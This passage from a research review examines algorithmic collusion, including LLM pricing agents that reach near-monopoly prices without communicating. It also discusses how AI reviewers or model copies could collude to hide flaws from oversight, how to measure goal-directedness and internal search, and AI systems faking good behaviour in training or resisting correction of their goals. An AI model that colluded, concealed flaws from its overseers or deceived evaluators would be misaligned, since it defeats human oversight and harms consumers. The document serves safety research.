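*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can stay above the competitive level even when only one of two sellers responds to the other. That seller uses a learning algorithm which guarantees that, in the long run, it could not have earned noticeably more by consistently replacing any of its prices with another. The second seller picks its prices at random from a fixed distribution, so it cannot threaten the first. Both sellers can benefit from the high prices, with neither able to gain by switching to another algorithm. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that the high prices cannot last if both sellers meet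 a similar standard.

Competition can also weaken because two firms' software makes the same mistakes. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models firms that use predictions to charge customers different prices. Suppose each firm's software misclassifies a rich customer as poor 20% of the time and offers a discount. If the mistakes are independent, 36% of rich customers get at least one discount. If the firms use identical software, only 20% do, even if neither program has any information about the other.

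### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest colluding or retaliating, or mention that the competitor was a computer. The agents saw up to 100 periods of past prices and could leave notes for themselves, but could communicate with each other only through their prices.

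The agents consistently reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Agents earned close to monopoly profits when they were repeatedly told in the prompt to protect profitability, and less when they were told that undercutting usually sells more. In February 2026, the researchers reran the experiment with the first prompt, using GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, much closer to the monopoly price of 1.92 than to the competitive price of 1.47. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly.

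The notes suggest that some agents reasoned about retaliation. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

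This is evidence of consequentialist reasoning, which the tables of stored values did not need. The evidence is limited because the sentences were rare and the effect was modest. The agents were also pursuing a goal the prompt gave them, and the experiment does not show that they wanted high prices for any other reason.

Prompting agents to be less patient had mixed results. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit. Prices hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) instead varied how far ahead the prompt told agents to look. Pairs of agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price when patient, and almost exactly the competitive price when myopic.

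Coordination can take forms other than matching high prices. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating directly. It also cites work in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants.

### When should collusion among many AI systems be hard?

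Drexler argues that people can use even very capable AI systems to check one another by arranging conditions that make collusion hard. The systems should have different aims, histories and knowledge, and should not interact repeatedly. A system that considered hiding a flaw would then have little reason to expect the others to hide it too, and no later chance to reward or punish them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what would make collusion "a losing strategy" even for a completely self-interested superintelligence.

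Incentives also matter. Each pricing program earned more when prices stayed high. A reviewer rewarded for finding flaws has an incentive to report them rather than collude. But if its reward rises when the work it reviews scores well, training may teach it to approve bad work, even if neither the reviewer nor the system that did the work plans to deceive anyone.

Keppo and colleagues' experiments test several of Drexler's conditions, although their agents did interact repeatedly. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

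| Agents in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic language model | 10% |
| Two language models with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that had stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient language models of different sizes | 21% |
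| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Different aims and unequal knowledge weakened coordination, as Drexler's argument predicts, but did not eliminate it. A difference in model size hardly weakened it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, and they came close to the competitive level only with five sellers. Keppo and colleagues also cite a field study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Diversity therefore helps, but developers cannot assume that any given difference between systems will be enough to prevent collusion.

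The strongest objection to Drexler's argument is that developers often run many copies of the same model. Copies share a training history and most of their knowledge, and they have the same aims if they receive the same instructions. They may also be able to collude without repeated play if they expect one another to choose alike, as the agents in the button example do. Being copies can help simple learners cooperate too. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a proof that, under certain conditions, two Q-learning players sharing a single table will learn to cooperate instead of always defecting.

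Suppose ten systems review a flawed design, and each has a 20% chance of reporting the flaw. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. If they are copies that always decide alike, that chance is 80%. The calculation is the same whether the copies hide the flaw deliberately or fail to notice it.

Developers can reduce the risk of collusion by using models with different training and giving them different information. Models from different companies may still share blind spots if they learned from much of the same text. Drexler's conditions are easier to meet in a large, varied group than with two systems that can interact freely, since each of the two needs to coordinate with only one partner.

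### Which kinds of collusion need goals?

Programs that only look up stored values can come to coordinate through repeated feedback. A fixed pricing rule can raise prices by changing what is profitable for a competitor. Copies of a model can fail in the same way without interacting, because they share the same training. None of these mechanisms requires an internal goal, although language models may also reason about retaliation when they set prices.

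Systems that have neither practised together nor learned similar habits would find it hard to collude without goals. Suppose systems from several developers work together once on an unfamiliar project, and a scheme works only if all of them hide the same problem. Each would have to work out what the others were likely to do and judge that the scheme served its own objective. If the benefit came only after the project ended, that objective would also have to outlast the project. Drexler's conditions make this kind of collusion difficult because they remove the easier ways to coordinate.

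Showing that every component lacks a goal would therefore rule out deliberate schemes of this kind, but not collusion in general. Developers would also have to test the components together, with the partners and rewards they will have when deployed. Testing a pricing program against one it had not trained with would have missed most of the coordination it showed with its training partner.

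## What findings would show that internal goals are unnecessary?

If developers could show that every part of a system lacked internal goals, they could rule out some kinds of collusion. The evidence needed to show that capable behaviour does not require such goals depends on whether the requirement is meant to be logical or practical. Block's conversation machine already shows that they are not logically required, because it behaves capably without any. To show that they are not required in practice, somebody would have to build a system of realistic size that does hard and varied work without comparing plans. One such system would reveal little about what training usually produces, so researchers would also have to examine many trained systems and count how many compare plans.

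### Scoring behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a goal. For example, suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. An observer who assumes nothing gives each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese considers every level of skill it might have. For each level, this observer expects the most random (maximum entropy) behaviour that would succeed that often, then keeps the level that best predicts what the mouse does.

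Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is then 80% towards and 20% away. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for the observer who assumes nothing:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. One that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

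If the observer doesn't know the goal, they can try many and keep the one that best predicts the mouse's behaviour. The result depends on which goals the observer allows. If a goal can refer to the mouse's own movements, any mouse that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for wanting to move exactly as it does, which is the same problem as with the brick. The observer can avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as who ends up with the cheese. But if the mouse wants something the observer didn't think to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

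The score also falls when a goal is easy. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target region beside a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four, even perfect behaviour scored lower for that goal, because more ways of acting would have succeeded.

### Different mice, same score

Identical behaviour gets the same score, whatever produces it. Suppose one mouse pictures where each direction leads and picks the one that leads to the cheese, while another has a reflex that turns it towards the smell. Both always reach the cheese, and both score 0.69.

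Now suppose a barrier blocks the cheese in half of the trials, and the mouse can get round it only by first stepping away. The mouse that looks ahead still chooses correctly every time and scores 0.69. The mouse with the reflex chooses wrongly in half of the trials, so assuming that it wants the cheese no longer helps the observer, and its score falls to 0. But a mouse with a second reflex, which turns it away from the smell whenever it sees a barrier, would score 0.69 in both settings without looking ahead.

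*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists conditions under which behavioural experiments could, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The agent must see everything, act optimally for its goal and adapt perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Even if one did, the experiments would show only what its actions achieve and would leave open how it chooses them.

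### What would demonstrate a search inside a network?

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* sets three conditions for planning: the agent forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. Internal goal-directed optimisation also needs a representation of the goal that determines which plans the agent follows.

Researchers could test each condition by changing the network's activity:

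- They would have to find at least two candidate plans in the network before it acts.
- If they made the network represent a wall across its preferred route, it should switch to the other one.
- If they edited its record of where the target is, it should plan a route to the new place while its map stays the same.
- Random changes of the same size should have none of these effects.

A plan that can be read from the network may play no part in its choices. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found that earlier probes of the Sokoban network had partly relied on activity that was only correlated with the plan. Edits based on a probe for the player's movements redirected the player in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels that store those movements.

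The Sokoban network meets much of this standard. When the researchers removed the connections that let competing routes suppress each other, two equally good routes for a box both stayed active. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and that the activity along its routes works somewhat like a value estimate. Unlike the training reward, this estimate does not count steps. The network tends to take shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

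*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests a stricter test for a goal representation, which is whether it can combine with other goals and with new knowledge about the world. The goal of running the Boston marathon, for example, can combine with the goal of avoiding injury. In the grid, a robot with such a goal could combine reaching the food with staying off wet squares. If it learned that a square was wet, it would find a dry route that it had never practised. A pattern of activity that only turned the robot towards one corner would fail.

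Even when a demonstration succeeds, other explanations may fit the network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that several algorithms matched its internal activity even under intervention. Researchers who find that a network's activity fits a search therefore also need to show that nothing simpler fits it equally well.

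Failing to find a search proves much less than finding one. The search may take a form that nobody looked for, or the tools may be too weak, as when a simple probe missed much of the map that a more flexible one recovered from GPT-OSS-20B. The network may also search only rarely. If it searches on one input in 1,000, researchers who examine 500 random inputs have about a 61% chance of never seeing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

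### Is there a fact to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither a system's behaviour nor its internal activity can establish whether it has goals. In their view, a measurement shows only how well the observer's model fits the system.

Several of their objections concern behaviour. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering about. If there is cheese, the mouse might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. If there are two mice, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

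Experiments can answer some of this. Researchers can add cheese to the grid, or swap it for another food, and see whether the mouse still comes. Each change narrows down the goal, although no series of changes will ever specify it completely. The same is true of people. A rough answer is often enough for safety. Developers who learned that a system was trying to avoid shutdown would not need to know exactly which kinds of shutdown it was trying to avoid. As Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the problem with two mice shows that goals can be very hard to measure, not that there are none.

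They also object to looking for goals inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese in its brain. They cite research on mice whose brains tracked progress through a task without needing to represent the goal itself.

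In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw parameters which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a good reason to doubt that a goal can be read directly from a network's parameters, but it is weaker evidence against methods that run the network and change its activity. The Sokoban researchers found the same kinds of channels, and the same competition between routes, in four more separately trained networks. But those networks shared one design, so a very different network might plan in a way that these methods would not detect.

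*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes intervening on a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or has mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". For example, researchers might overwrite a robot's record of where the food is. If the robot heads for the new place, the record was controlling its behaviour. If other parts of the robot later restore the old record, the robot also stabilises its goal, which would matter to anyone trying to correct the robot.

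Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations, which require no assumptions about what the agents want. Simulations could reveal dangerous behaviour, but as with the mice, it would be hard to tell which mechanism produced it. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their argument succeeds against the idea that a single score could reveal a system's true goal, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that researchers can tell whether a system compares plans. For example, people can see from a chess program's code that it searches through possible moves, even if they disagree about whether it wants to win.

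### Behaviour or structure?

Researchers also disagree about which kind of evidence should define goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, an online essay, defends a definition based on behaviour, because people worry about what goal-directed systems might do. It accepts that knowing a system's structure is probably the only practical way to find out how it would behave in every situation. A commenter objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily adopt any behaviour to deceive people. The reply was that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, although by then it could be too late for its developers.

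*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* defines a second kind of goal-directedness, which a system has to the extent that its internal structure can be separated into a fairly compact goal and a process that pursues it. A program that solves mazes by good rules of thumb and one that systematically explores the paths might behave alike, but only the second would clearly qualify. A commenter replied that the two would behave differently in some maze, so they match only in the mazes people have tried. That is probably true of any two programs of practical size, so structure is useful even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because it helps predict what a program will do in mazes nobody has tried.

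A purely behavioural definition also settles the question about capability in advance. If reliable success in many settings counts as goal-directedness, as in Soares's account of wanting, a capable system is goal-directed by definition. Only a structural definition leaves open whether a collection of rules of thumb could achieve the same success, a question the essay lists among its unsolved problems.

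### Results that would show search is unnecessary

The clearest evidence would be a system that does long, unfamiliar work and whose computation people understand well enough to rule out search. Their explanation would have to predict what the system does on new tasks and after deliberate changes to its internals. It would also have to be nearly complete, because an explanation that correctly predicts 99% of an agent's actions on a 500-step project still misses about five, and the agent might have chosen those five by comparing plans. Existing work is far from this standard. Even in the small Sokoban network, the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels.

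One such system would show that search is unnecessary for the work it does. Search might still be necessary for other work or arise from other training methods. The system's abilities could also have come from a search during training, or from people who planned for it.

Researchers could also disable a capable agent's search and test whether it does equally well on new long tasks. They would have to give both versions the same amount of computing. Suppose the original compares 100 plans before every decision, using 100 units of computing on each. If the altered version gets only 100 units and does worse, the reason may be the reduced computing rather than the loss of search. The researchers would have to let it use all 10,000 units on other calculations, and retrain it to do so. They would also have to count the computing used in training, since a network can learn in advance what a search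 would have found.

The tasks have to be long enough for small weaknesses to compound, because a short test could easily miss them. If the two versions did equally well, the researchers would have to check that retraining had not rebuilt the search in another part of the network, in the agent's written reasoning or in a program it calls.

A proof could cover many tasks at once, but it would have to show that every task in some broad and realistic class has a policy that is small, fast and free of search. If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, as most complexity theorists believe, that class could not include every planning problem. The proof would also need an exact definition of search, because limits on size and speed do not exclude it. For example, a program that finds a route to food on a grid by numbering the squares outwards from the food is small and fast, yet many people would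 say that it searches. Proving that a suitable policy exists would also not show whether training would find it or produce a planner instead.

### Results that would show search is necessary

A proof that internal goals are necessary would show that every small, fast program for some class of tasks must compare candidate plans somewhere in its computation. The proof would have to derive this from the limits on the program's size and running time, because a huge lookup table could make the same choices without comparing plans. Someone would also have to show that the class includes useful work such as scientific research.

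Experiments could provide less conclusive evidence that internal goals are necessary. Developers could train many kinds of network while penalising any sign of search. If every network either fell short of capable performance or developed search anyway, and its ability rose and fell with the search, that would be good reason to think the tasks require search. It would not be certain, because another design might succeed without it.

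Finding a search in every ordinary trained network would support only the claim about what training produces, and a few examples are not enough even for that. The Sokoban researchers found the same planning machinery in all five networks they examined. But if 45% of such networks lacked it, there would still be about a 5% chance that all five would have it. If twenty out of twenty had it, the same reasoning would lower the 45% to about 14%, but only for networks of the same design trained on the same puzzle.

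### From a plan to a lasting goal

None of these results would show that a system has a goal that outlasts its task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of criteria and tests, includes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari. A system at level 2 maintains a goal within a single context, and a system at level 3 does so despite distractions. A system sustains its own goals from one context to another only at level 4. A search discovered while a system works on one task is consistent with any of these three levels.

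A lasting goal would have to influence unrelated tasks in the same direction. For example, researchers might find a pattern of activity that makes an agent acquire extra computing power while it books flights, writes code and edits essays, even when the task doesn't need it. Weakening the pattern should reduce this behaviour in all three tasks. If the pattern appeared only in coding tasks that needed more power, it would probably be part of a plan for those tasks.

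Short tests can provide some evidence about long-term goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if tomorrow's situation captures everything through which an agent's actions can affect next week's outcome, the agent must look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's situation as towards next week's outcome. An agent with a lasting goal should therefore show signs of it in a one-day test, if the observer measures enough of the situation. Such signs do not prove that the agent has a lasting goal, because it may aim for a particular result tomorrow and nothing beyond it.

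A lasting goal might also have no single representation to edit. Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems would fake good behaviour during training to gain power, distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a messy system, a tendency to gather resources might come from hundreds of separate habits. Weakening any one of them might then change little, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the system had no lasting goal. They would have to look for a common direction in its behaviour across many tasks as well as a common mechanism.
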